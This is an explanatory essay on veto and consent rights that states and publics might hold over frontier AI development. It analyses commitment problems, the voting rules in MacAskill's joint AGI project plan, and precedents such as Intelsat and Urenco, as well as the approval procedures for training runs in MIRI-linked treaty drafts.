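# Veto rights for states and publics over frontier AI development

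## What a veto over AI development is, and the problem it is meant to solve

A veto over AI development is the power of someone other than the developer to stop a particular step in building or releasing an AI system. Different proposals would give this power to a member state of a joint project, a party to a treaty, a single government, a trust written into a company's founding documents, or a body of citizens. The proposals respond to much the same worry. A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable systems, and the consequences affect people who have no vote in those companies and often none in the country where they are based.

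Suppose the Netherlands strikes a deal with the United States. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that advanced chip factories depend on, which gives the Dutch government bargaining power. It agrees to put American orders first, turn away certain other customers and back no rival AI project. In return, the United States promises a fixed share of the income from American AI, cheap access to the best models, and a say before anyone releases a system far beyond human ability. Both governments intend to keep the agreement. Five years later, the American systems are far ahead, the factories have their machines, and AI is designing replacements for the parts that used to come from abroad. If the United States then pays only half of what it promised, or consults the Dutch the day after a release, the Dutch can do little more than complain.

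The deal is invented, but its elements come from real proposals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests, as one of its more speculative ideas, that shared access to frontier AI and its benefits could give states a reason to join a governance regime. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that if the United States denied Britain frontier AI, Britain's only credible alternative would be to side with China. Another proposal, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, calls the ally's position the "Vassal's Wager", in which a state sides with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will still respect its sovereignty once nobody can resist it.

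### The commitment problem

Such a promise may be worthless even if it is made in good faith, for a reason political scientists identified in studying war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why two rational governments might fight even though fighting is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. Part of the explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

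In his model of a rising power, states A and B divide something worth 1 in every period. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period and a higher p₂ from the second period on. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would rather concede than fight over, whatever the two agreed before. The most A can do for B in advance is to let B have everything in the first period. Fearon shows that even this is too little, and that B does better to attack at once, whenever

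δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one.

In this model, B fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" after A has grown. It does not expect an invasion, and no one is deceived about anyone's motives. One of his examples is Russia before 1914. Its leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to calm Austria and Germany, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would push further, so the promise was not worth proposing.

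Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found one mechanism behind this and several related cases. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to be shared after each side gets what it could secure alone. In the rising-power case, if war destroys a fraction d of the prize and both sides are patient, this happens when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning. A war that destroys a fifth of the prize is therefore rational for the declining side if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

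Allies do not usually go to war over access to AI models, so applying this argument to them takes some care. Powell's version is easier to apply because it covers any inefficient way of locking in a share, not only war. One of his examples is a government that uses bureaucratic means to insulate a policy from its political opponents. For the Dutch, locking in a share would mean withholding the machines and building something with other partners.

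The deal can fail even when both sides would gain from it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose American AI brings in 1 a year for ten years. If the Dutch refuse the deal at the start, they can secure 0.3 a year for the decade, the Americans get 0.5, and duplicated effort wastes the remaining 0.2. Both would do better with a lasting split of 0.4 for the Dutch and 0.6 for the Americans. But suppose that from the third year on, the American lead is so large that refusing would get the Dutch only 0.05 a year. Washington then has no reason to pay them more than that. The Dutch can count on 0.8 from the first two years and 0.4 from the other eight, or 1.2 in all, compared with 3 from refusing at the start. Even if the Americans handed over all the income from the first two years, the Dutch would get 2.4, which is still less than 3.

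By contrast, an ally with no alternative today will sign, because a weak promise is better than nothing, and it will get roughly what the stronger side later chooses to give. This is the Vassal's Wager again. A party's outside option is what it can expect if it leaves or ignores an agreement, and the ally's bargaining power depends on the outside option it has now.

The outcome depends on how large the shift in power is and how fast it comes. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which each concession makes the stronger side slightly stronger. The two sides never fight if power shifts smoothly, but a sudden jump can lead them to fight. In the smooth case, the stronger side gradually raises its demands, always leaving the other just willing to accept them. If the American lead grows gradually, the United States and its allies might therefore avoid a rupture, but the Dutch might still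 lose most of their share.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's work to AI, puts the chance above 50% that a country which developed superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks) on its own would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage is a lead so great that no other state could constrain the country. The figure is a personal judgement, not based on a model. The essay grants that the risk of losing trade and military partners slightly discourages countries from breaking treaties in ordinary times, but argues that a decisive advantage by definition removes this check. Fearon makes the related point that in repeated dealings, the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation only if the injured party will still be able to retaliate.

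Both models leave out much of what binds allies, such as shared institutions and voters who dislike seeing a friend cheated. These may hold a government to its word even when it could get away with breaking it. But a lead in AI can also make a government less willing to cooperate. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump explained his lack of interest in deeper cooperation on AI by saying, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). He was talking about a rival, and an ally might fare better, but the reason he gave would apply to an ally too.

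### Power now in place of a promise about later

Fearon also describes a solution for cases where the sources of strength can be transferred. The rising state may gain by giving some of them up, because the other side then has less to fear from waiting. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that won territory was expected to let its neighbours make matching gains.

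A veto is a small transfer of this kind. The weaker party uses its leverage, while it still has some, to gain immediate power over a named decision. The leading party (the state or company closest to building the most capable AI, and so best able to go ahead alone) then cannot take that decision without the weaker party's agreement. The weaker party no longer has to guess whether the leading party will keep its old promises.

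In the example, suppose a Dutch veto over releases keeps the Dutch share at 0.35 per year from the third year on. The Dutch then collect 3.6 over the decade, more than the 3 they could get by refusing. The Americans collect 6.4, more than the 5 they would get without a deal. A leader might therefore agree to give an ally a veto, because it needs the ally now and the ally would stay out without one.

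The veto protects the Dutch share only because the Dutch can threaten to use it, and they could use the same threat to win a trade concession that has nothing to do with AI. Using a veto to extract a payment or favour unrelated to its purpose is called hold-up. A more basic problem is that a veto on paper is itself a promise that the leader will stop when someone says no, and a leader far enough ahead may break it like any other promise. That risk explains the interest in vetoes backed by some physical control over the machines. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* advises middle powers to demand kill switches (mechanisms for shutting down a data centre) at American sites, but only at a late stage, once governments have grasped what is at stake. Whether anything would make a leader comply is a separate bargaining problem.

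The same structure can appear inside one country. A young company that needs the support of investors, staff and the public has good reason to promise that it will put safety before profit, but less reason to keep that promise once it has become indispensable. A charter, the founding legal document that fixes a company's purpose and who controls it, can give an outside body the power to refuse certain steps from the beginning, while the company still needs their support.

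### Terms

Strictly, a veto is one party's power to stop a decision that the others support. A consent right is a veto limited to a named list of decisions, such as releasing a model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues for something close to this, with countries other than the United States having real influence over relatively few decisions. The reasons given are that the US government is more likely to accept such an arrangement and that bureaucracy is less likely to overwhelm it.

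When several parties vote, a blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal defeats a proposal under a given voting rule. A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half, such as two thirds. With nine equal votes and a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs six votes, so four refusals defeat it. If a proposal needs k out of n equal votes, the blocking minority is n − k + 1. Under unanimity, that number is one, so every member has a veto.

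Deadlock occurs when decision-makers fail to reach a decision, and the default outcome is what happens in that case. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, for example by requiring a separate body's consent. It matters here because a simple majority could otherwise repeal a veto once it became inconvenient to them.

A training run is the computation that produces a model, and a frontier training run produces one at or beyond the most capable level so far. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total FLOP measures the size of a run. This measure is useful for writing rules because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, when nobody knows for certain what the finished model will be able to do. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a veto over releasing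 them is of little use after a copy has left the developer's control.

### Three questions, and a trap in the third

For any proposal, it helps to ask who holds the veto, which decision it covers, and what happens if nobody agrees. Saying that the Dutch in the example had "a say" doesn't answer any of these questions. What happens if nobody agrees is the easiest to overlook, and it can reverse the effect of the other two.

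A veto can create a deadlock that either prevents an AI training run or keeps one going, depending on whether the veto applies to starting or stopping the run. Suppose Norway and Canada jointly own a large data centre, and Norway wants to start a training run that Canada thinks is too dangerous. If a run can start only when both agree, Canada's veto prevents it. Now suppose the run is half finished when a test turns up something alarming, and Canada wants to halt it but Norway does not. If a run can be stopped only when both agree, Norway's veto keeps it going.

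Besides a right to refuse at the beginning, a party worried about dangerous runs therefore needs either a rule that ends the run unless everyone renews their consent, or its own switch to stop it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan for a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, includes elements of both. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, and decrypting the model's weights would require agreement from two thirds of the founders. If each founder can use the switch alone, the machines will tend to stay off when founders disagree. This suits cautious founders, but it also lets a single founder with a grievance stop everything.

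As of early December 2026, there is no sign that any state or public outside a developer's own country holds a binding veto over a frontier training run. The accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September leaves compliance reviews to a committee of each company's own board, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes a call by more than 20 world leaders for control of frontier models, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* covers a French-led declaration. Neither the call nor the declaration is binding. A government may be able to keep a finished model off its own market, but only after the training run has ended.

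## Votes for member states inside a joint AGI project

A state could get a binding say over frontier AI by owning part of the project that builds it. In January 2026, Forethought published the philosopher William MacAskill's fairly detailed plan for a joint project of this kind, which ends with a plain-English draft of the treaty. MacAskill calls the plan work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but they still matter because small differences in wording determine whether America's partners could block anything.

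Under MacAskill's proposal, nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply things that advanced chip factories need. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

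Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The US gets 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Half of that 10% is divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries may vote.

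### What counts as a major decision

Most decisions need a simple majority, which the US has by itself. The draft treaty sets a higher bar for "major decisions", which include:

- which company gets the contract to develop AGI
- limits on the AI's constitution, the document that describes how it should behave (one limit would rule out loyalty to a single country or person)
- when to deploy a model
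- when to release a model's weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- whether to turn away a willing member
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

In MacAskill's summary, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. He gives no reason for dropping the founders' condition and presents the draft as the same proposal in more detail, so this large omission is probably an oversight.

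The draft does not require a supermajority to start or stop a training run. It would require one to agree on a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules tying further development to safety measures, and the partners could use that policy to attach conditions to training runs. But the draft has no provision for what happens if they fail to agree on a policy. On a plain reading, the US could then start a run with its own votes, and the other eight members could not stop it.

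### Who can block

Suppose countries buy all 23 points on sale, the countries in good standing vote their 10 points, and nobody abstains. A major decision then needs 66.7 of the 100 points. The US can block any major decision alone, because everyone else together has 48 points. The other eight founders can't, even if they vote together, because the remaining members would still have 85 points. To block a major decision the US supports, the eight would need more than 18 further points from countries outside the founding group.

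To reach two thirds of the vote, the US needs 14.7 points beyond its own, and it could get them without any ally's support. A country that bought all 23 points could give the US that majority or help the eight allies block it. That country could be China, which MacAskill would encourage to join.

Under the founders' condition, however, any four founders can block a decision, and New Zealand's refusal would count as much as Germany's. The US therefore needs the support of five of its eight allies. Four of those allies are Five Eyes members and the other four are chip suppliers, so either group could block a decision by voting together.

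Without the condition, the allies have no veto of their own. Amendments also count as major decisions under the draft treaty, so the US and a few friendly equity buyers could rewrite the voting rule even if all eight allies objected.

The draft also does not specify whether non-voting shares count towards the total from which the two thirds is calculated. If only voting shares count, and companies and individuals hold c of the 100 points as non-voting shares, the US has 52/(100 − c) of the votes. The US can then take every major decision alone once c reaches 22, because 52/78 is two thirds.

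The US might be in that position on the first day. If the founders hold their full stakes from the start and nobody has yet bought any of the 23 points, the US has 67.5% of the 77 points that exist. The project would presumably choose the company and settle the limits on the AI's constitution among its earliest decisions.

It is also unclear who would cast the votes for the 10% pool. MacAskill would give seats on the board of governors to countries with more than 1% of the investment. Hardly any country would reach that level through the pool. Splitting 5 points equally among some 190 countries would give each less than 0.03, and India, with a little under a fifth of the world's people, would get about 0.9 from the part based on population. These countries would also not have paid for their equity, so it may not count as investment. If the pool carries no votes, the US reaches two thirds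 of the vote once companies hold 12 points.

The result reverses if a major decision needs two thirds of all equity, including the shares that cannot vote. Each non-voting share then counts as a vote against. If companies own all 23 points, the eight allies can block a decision with their 15, because at most 62 points can be cast in favor, which is less than two thirds.

| Assumption (no founders' condition) | US share of the total that counts | Can the US decide alone? | Can the eight allies block together? |
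|---|---|---|---|
| Countries own and vote all the equity | 52% | No | No |
| Companies hold 22 points; only voting shares count | 66.7% | Yes | No |
| None of the 23 points sold yet; only voting shares count | 67.5% | Yes | No |
| The 10% pool does not vote and companies hold 12 points; only voting shares count | 66.7% | Yes | No |
| Companies hold 23 points; all equity counts | 52% | No | Yes |

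With the founders' condition, the US would need five allies in every row, so restoring that clause to the treaty would matter more to the allies than a few extra points of equity. Even doubling their joint stake, to 30%, would leave them short of the third they need to block a decision.

### What the plan takes from Intelsat

MacAskill borrowed much of this design from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar describe its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The US, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under an interim agreement. Members invested capital and earned a return, while outside companies competed for contracts to build the technology. The AGI plan keeps these funding and contracting arrangements, along with the small founding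 group and the American majority.

Intelsat based votes on telephone traffic, which gave the US 60.1% at the start and guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many members joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the US also needed at least 4 points from Europe. For certain decisions, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if sixty days passed without agreement. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently if the other three countries sided with the US.

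This formula avoids the problem of voteless shares. Since the 12.5 points had to come from members other than the US, a larger American share could not replace them. A treaty for AGI could use the same wording. Intelsat also had a rule for what happened if members failed to agree, which MacAskill's draft lacks.

The members settled most decisions under the interim agreement without a vote, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough note that draws partly on conversations with language models. The voting rule may still have mattered, because members who expect to lose a vote have a reason to compromise beforehand.

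The interim agreement favoured the US in exchange for a promise to negotiate a permanent one. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it. Everyone had expected this because they expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The Europeans could accept a weak position in 1964 knowing that they would bargain from a stronger one later.

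MacAskill's draft treaty is also an interim arrangement, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI being developed, or by 2045 if that is sooner. But the allies may be weaker in the second negotiation, because they would have supplied the machines and the money, and the AGI would already exist. Forethought notes that the US may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance grows. Copying Intelsat's timetable therefore makes the commitment problem worse. The treaty would be safer for the allies if it kept the interim voting rule in force until the founders agreed on a replacement.

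Intelsat is debatable evidence that the US would accept such limits. The American government chose a joint system without much pressure from its allies, because it wanted to win goodwill in developing countries and a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. A system imposed by one country would have defeated that purpose. Armed forces also ran their own classified satellites, so governments did not have to share decisions about the most sensitive part of the technology. Military uses of AGI seem hard to separate in the same way, since one model could serve both civilian and military purposes.

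The US could have built the Intelsat satellites alone, but American AI companies depend on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. MacAskill and Hadshar think this dependence gives US allies more bargaining power than they had in 1964, but that it could also make the negotiations slower.

### Why MacAskill accepts an American majority

MacAskill's main reason for giving the US this much influence is feasibility. The US leads in AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative to a joint project is one dominated by the US, whether the government or private companies run it. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he concedes that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's people. He argues that it may still be the best option available, assuming that no such project can succeed without the US and that the US would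 not accept less influence.

He also argues that most of the benefit comes from two features. The project should have at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and it should make the leading country less likely to slide into dictatorship. An American majority on routine matters is compatible with both and speeds up decisions. The allies' consent is needed only on decisions where it protects them most.

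The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the allies having a real veto over major decisions. MacAskill writes that the threats needed to bring the US in "might not even need to be particularly credible", because the US would still control the vast majority of what happens. That control also makes the deal worth less to the allies. If a later draft strengthened their veto, they would need more leverage to get the US to sign.

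### Two proposals without a voting rule

Other plans for joint projects contain less detail about votes for member states. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Countries that signed up would prohibit all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and would order cloud-computing providers to prevent them. That limit is a thousandth of the 10²⁷ FLOP in MacAskill's draft.

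MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as those that already existed, and try to make them provably safe. It would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded. Otherwise it would stop building and wait for new evidence. The default is therefore a halt, which suits cautious member states. But the proposal does not specify who would judge whether the models were provably safe, or by what vote.

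Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify whether the US or China, which they name as possible champions of the project, could stop the work alone if the two disagreed about whether a model had passed. They expect membership to give states a meaningful influence over the direction of AI, but without a decision rule there is no way to tell how much. They do say that they are describing one possible future and leaving aside its political feasibility and the detailed rules for a ban.

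A more recent plan leaves out the superpowers. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) call on "bridge powers" to build frontier models together. These are countries with substantial AI talent and computing power, but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. The aim is that they won't have to choose between depending on American or Chinese systems and falling behind.

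The Blueprint contains no voting rule either. It leaves the founding members free to make their own choices, and calls for a governance structure that avoids the "lengthy consensus processes" of some earlier projects. Member states would oversee the partnership, while appointed leaders would have freedom to run it. The founders would decide later whether to license the models, release them openly or let a central body deploy them. Members would want a consent right over this decision more than over any other the plan leaves open.

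A veto within a joint AGI project without the US would bind only the project's members, so the US could still release whatever it liked. The project could, however, improve its members' outside option by giving them a good model of their own.

How much it would improve that option depends on whether the partners could get near the frontier. The Blueprint puts American computing capacity in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 79,000 for the other six members of the G7. Abecassis and colleagues argue that good research choices can make up for some of the gap. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the US and China. That number includes people who left home for American laboratories, and the partnership would still have to recruit them.

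The plan's notes acknowledge that it assumes continued access to hardware that would in practice be American-made. The US would have no vote in the partnership but could still cripple it by refusing to sell the chips.

An article presenting the memo, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, describes work by France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol on training a model across several national computing centres. Each centre would keep control of its own data and machines. If a member of such a network lost an argument, it could at least withdraw its machines, though this might only slow the others down.

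### Urenco and the rule of unanimity

Uranium enrichment provides a working example of consent rights over a dangerous technology. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium to make fuel for power stations, and the same process, taken further, can produce material for bombs. In March 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty at Almelo to develop centrifuges together. The resulting company, Urenco, is now a major supplier of enriched uranium.

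Article II of the treaty *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971) sets up a Joint Committee in which each government has one representative and one vote. The committee "shall take all its decisions by unanimous vote".

The committee decides on proposals to send centrifuge information, equipment or material outside the three countries, and on licences to use the technology there. It also approves the sites of major plants and the makeup of the joint companies, and settles questions about secrecy and safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons. Each government thus has consent rights over a specified set of decisions, most of them hard to reverse, while the companies build and run the plants.

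The committee must be unanimous to approve an export, so any one government can block it. But the committee must also be unanimous to give the companies an order, so a single government cannot use it to halt something that all three approved earlier. That government would have to rely on its own laws, which apply only on its own territory. If an AGI project copied this rule, any one party could block the export of a model's weights but might not be able to shut the model down.

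Article III sets a different default for new research. A member must offer any new commercial research programme on centrifuges to the joint companies before starting it. If they have not accepted within four months, the member may go ahead alone. Before using the results, it must offer them to the joint companies on fair terms and wait up to another four months. A member that does not want to pursue a line of research therefore cannot stop another from doing so. In an AI project, though, the same clause would let the leading party carry out a dangerous training run after a short wait, so a treaty meant to prevent such runs would have to leave it out.

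The veto is hard to remove because every party must accept an amendment in writing. Disputes over the treaty's meaning can go to arbitrators, who decide by majority, unless any party objects on security grounds. After the first ten years, a member may leave on one year's notice, but its duties on secrecy and nuclear weapons continue until the members make new arrangements for them.

The arrangement has lasted, and the need for unanimity did not paralyse the business. The Dutch government's treaty database lists all three parties as bound since July 1971 and shows no termination (Verdragenbank, *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany*). A 2005 agreement provided a framework for the partners to cooperate with France after Urenco and the French company Areva had formed a joint venture in centrifuge technology (Tractatenblad, 2005). Laka's critical history,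 *URENCO 1970‒2020*, describes fifty years that did not go smoothly, but also a company that became a major player on the world market.

The Urenco model might not work for AGI. The Almelo treaty gives the three partners an equal interest in the joint companies, and none of them had a lead comparable to the one the US has in AI. Forethought reports that smaller organisations and those dealing with security are more likely to require unanimity, and Urenco fits both descriptions. MacAskill's project would also deal with security, but its nine founders would find it harder to agree than Urenco's three, and the US would expect to be in charge.

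A compromise would be to require unanimity for a few decisions, such as releasing model weights and amending the treaty, and to keep the founders' two-thirds majority for everything else on MacAskill's list. Intelsat's partners never had that much protection, but they also had less to fear from satellites than member states would from AGI.

### Slowness, leaks and concentrated power

MacAskill lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of a joint project. A slow project might fall behind its competitors, or manage its own AI so badly that it loses control of it. His voting rule deals with most of this by letting the US decide routine matters alone. He also expects a project with pooled resources to have a larger lead than an American one, which would let it move more slowly. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months during very rapid progress could be hugely valuable. A delay of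 that length while the founders argue over a deployment would then do little harm and might even help. This holds only if the lead is real, because the US would see every month of argument as a loss if a Chinese project were close behind.

Setting up the project could take longer than running it. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent. The US passed the law behind it in August 1962, the partners signed two years later, and the first satellite went up in April 1965. But MacAskill and Hadshar attribute part of this speed to Europe's weak bargaining position. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. Allies that controlled part of the chip supply would have more reason to hold out for better terms.

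The more countries take part, the harder it becomes to keep secrets. MacAskill proposes starting with countries that already share secrets. The Five Eyes do, but he also includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders because of their leverage over chips. The founders whose membership does most to restrain the US are therefore outside its closest intelligence arrangement. Forethought's study of Intelsat suggests either admitting only the Five Eyes or giving full technical access to a small core of founders and less to everyone else. The first option would remove the chip suppliers' votes, and the second would leave some members voting on systems they could not examine.

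Hausenloy and colleagues accept a similar trade-off. They would let many states join the ban on outside development, but restrict the most advanced research to a small, vetted group working on computers disconnected from outside networks. They also admit that putting the work in one place could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative, though this would be somewhat less secure.

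Urenco's history gives some support to the worry about leaks. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. The committee's veto over exports didn't prevent this because Khan took the designs without seeking its approval. Model weights are easier to copy than centrifuges are to build, so theft would be an even greater risk for an AGI project.

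The objection that a joint project would concentrate power is harder to answer. If the project had a monopoly on AGI, it would hold power that would otherwise be split among several competing companies. MacAskill considers this a serious disadvantage compared with well-regulated private development. He replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any single member, because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on checks. He adds that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so relying on the typical leader in a group is safer than relying on a single leader picked at random.

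Both parts of the reply assume that the other members can outvote or block the one that goes wrong. Under the founders' condition, a US government that wanted to write loyalty to itself into the AI's constitution would have to persuade five allies, but under the draft treaty as written, it might not need any of them. The project would then concentrate power without the check that was supposed to make this acceptable, and competing private companies under ordinary regulation would look safer.

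MacAskill himself has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the plan, according to another Forethought footnote to the newsletter version. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make companies work out how to get AI to do what people intend. If he is right about both, there is less reason to risk creating a monopoly that can stop and start development at will.

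## Approval rules for dangerous training runs

States could also get a say over dangerous AI without building it together. Under a treaty, companies and governments would keep their separate laboratories, but the largest training runs would need outside permission or be illegal. Who has the votes would matter even more than in a joint project, because the parties to the treaty would be voting on everybody's projects rather than just their own.

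Two detailed drafts come from people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The drafts appeared about two months apart in 2025 and share much of their wording, but give votes to very different groups of states.

### Fifteen votes or two

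The September draft is on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would create an agency with an Executive Council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the US, China, Russia, Britain and France) would always have seats. The treaty's parties would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats for every region. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. If the council did not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide. Appointing or recalling the Director-General would require a two-thirds majority.

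If all fifteen council members vote, eight votes decide the outcome. The five permanent members could therefore be outvoted ten to five on rules for their own companies. They could block a decision more easily by staying away, because the council needs ten members for a quorum. Six absences prevent any vote, so the five would need only one elected member to join their boycott.

In November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) replaced this council with one that starts with two members, the US and China. Both must agree to any new decision. Each can also veto actions by the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the treaty from day to day. The two powers may invite other states into their discussions and share sensitive information with them, but those states have no vote.

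Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that decision-making should reflect who has power over AI. No agreement can work without the US and China, so its rules have to suit both. They also want a treaty that can change as quickly as the technology does, which is easier when few states have to agree. Because the two governments don't trust each other, the draft lets each check compliance independently.

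The September council would be fairer to countries that don't build frontier AI, but it is hard to see why the US would join it. Eight states could tighten the limits on American companies, or loosen the limits on Chinese ones, against American wishes. A country that might build superintelligence alone has little reason to give up that option for a vote it expects to lose. The November draft is more realistic in this respect, but the other parties would have to obey limits they could not vote on. Staying out would be worse for them, because non-members could not own large numbers of AI chips.

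Scher and colleagues leave the council's final membership to negotiation, and expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may get seats. The Netherlands would be an obvious candidate. But each new member would have a full veto, so a larger council would deadlock more often. A Dutch seat would also bring less power than it seems to, because under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors approve individual training runs.

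The consensus rule could make it harder to investigate cheating. The council approves challenge inspections, which inspectors carry out when they suspect cheating. The September draft requires a majority for these, but the November draft's article on the council makes no exception to the need for consensus. On that wording, China could block an inspection of a Chinese site. The Americans would then have to rely on their own intelligence services, which the draft at least allows.

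### One training run, two signatures

Suppose a Japanese company wants to train a new language model under the November treaty. If the run takes less than 10²² FLOP, which sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could do in about a week, the company can go ahead without telling anyone. A run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal. That limit is fairly strict even by 2025 standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for improvements in training methods.

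Say the run needs 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is between the two limits and would occupy a thousand H100s for about six days at full speed. Japan must report the run to the technical body in advance and provide all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre then check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Training can begin only after both have approved it in writing. Japan has no vote, although the company and the data centre are Japanese.

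The rules are stricter if the company wants to build on an older model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall those copies, so the draft limits further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP, which would make the company's run illegal. However, the technical body can allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes its Director-General considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless the US or China vetoes the exception.

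So a disagreement between the two powers prevents a run from starting, but may not stop one already under way. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities during a run, the technical body can order a pause. But each power can veto the body's decisions, and the draft does not exempt pause orders. On a plain reading, China could keep a run going after the technical body had ordered it to stop. The inspectors could not easily prevent this, because they approve runs before training begins and the draft has no procedure for withdrawing approval. Scher and colleagues may not have intended this, and a sentence exempting pause orders from the veto would fix it.

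### A tighter limit that expires

The limits can also change. If researchers discover a method that gets the same results from a tenth of the computation, the Director-General can immediately divide both limits by ten. These emergency limits expire after thirty days unless the council approves them. If either the US or China refuses, the old limits return, even though everyone still has the new method. Deadlock in this case restores the looser rule, whereas it stops the Japanese company's run.

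How much this matters depends on the size of the run. Suppose the US wants to keep the tighter limits and China does not. Once the old limits return, a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is legal again but still needs US approval, so the US could enforce the tighter limit on its own by refusing each such run. It cannot do this below 10²² FLOP, where runs need no approval. With the new method, a run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP would produce a model as good as one that used to take 5 × 10²² FLOP. The thirty-day rule also applies to emergency changes in how many chips may go unmonitored and which research is prohibited, and approval of individual runs is a poor substitute for either kind of change.

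The September draft has the same thirty-day rule, but eight of its fifteen council members could make the tighter limits permanent, even if the US and China both voted no. Neither version's article on emergency changes settles whether the Director-General could reissue the same change on the thirty-first day.

A good reason to let emergency limits expire is that, if they lasted until both superpowers agreed to lift them, an appointed official and one superpower could bind the other indefinitely. Neither superpower would be likely to accept that. The official would also be hard to replace, because under the November draft the US and China must agree on the appointment of the Director-General, who serves for four years. If they could not agree on a successor, there might be nobody to declare an emergency.

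The veto does protect a cautious country against a permanent relaxation of the limits, because neither country can raise them without the other's consent. The ban would last until both were satisfied. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until research on controlling AI has a years-long record of success. They cite the Statement on Superintelligence, which also asks for strong public support, but their draft leaves the decision to the council.

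### A board that has to vote to continue

Approval rules can make a training run easy to stop and hard to restart. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes this for a project that the US government would run alone. She considers how to make such a project less dangerous but takes no position on whether it is a good idea.

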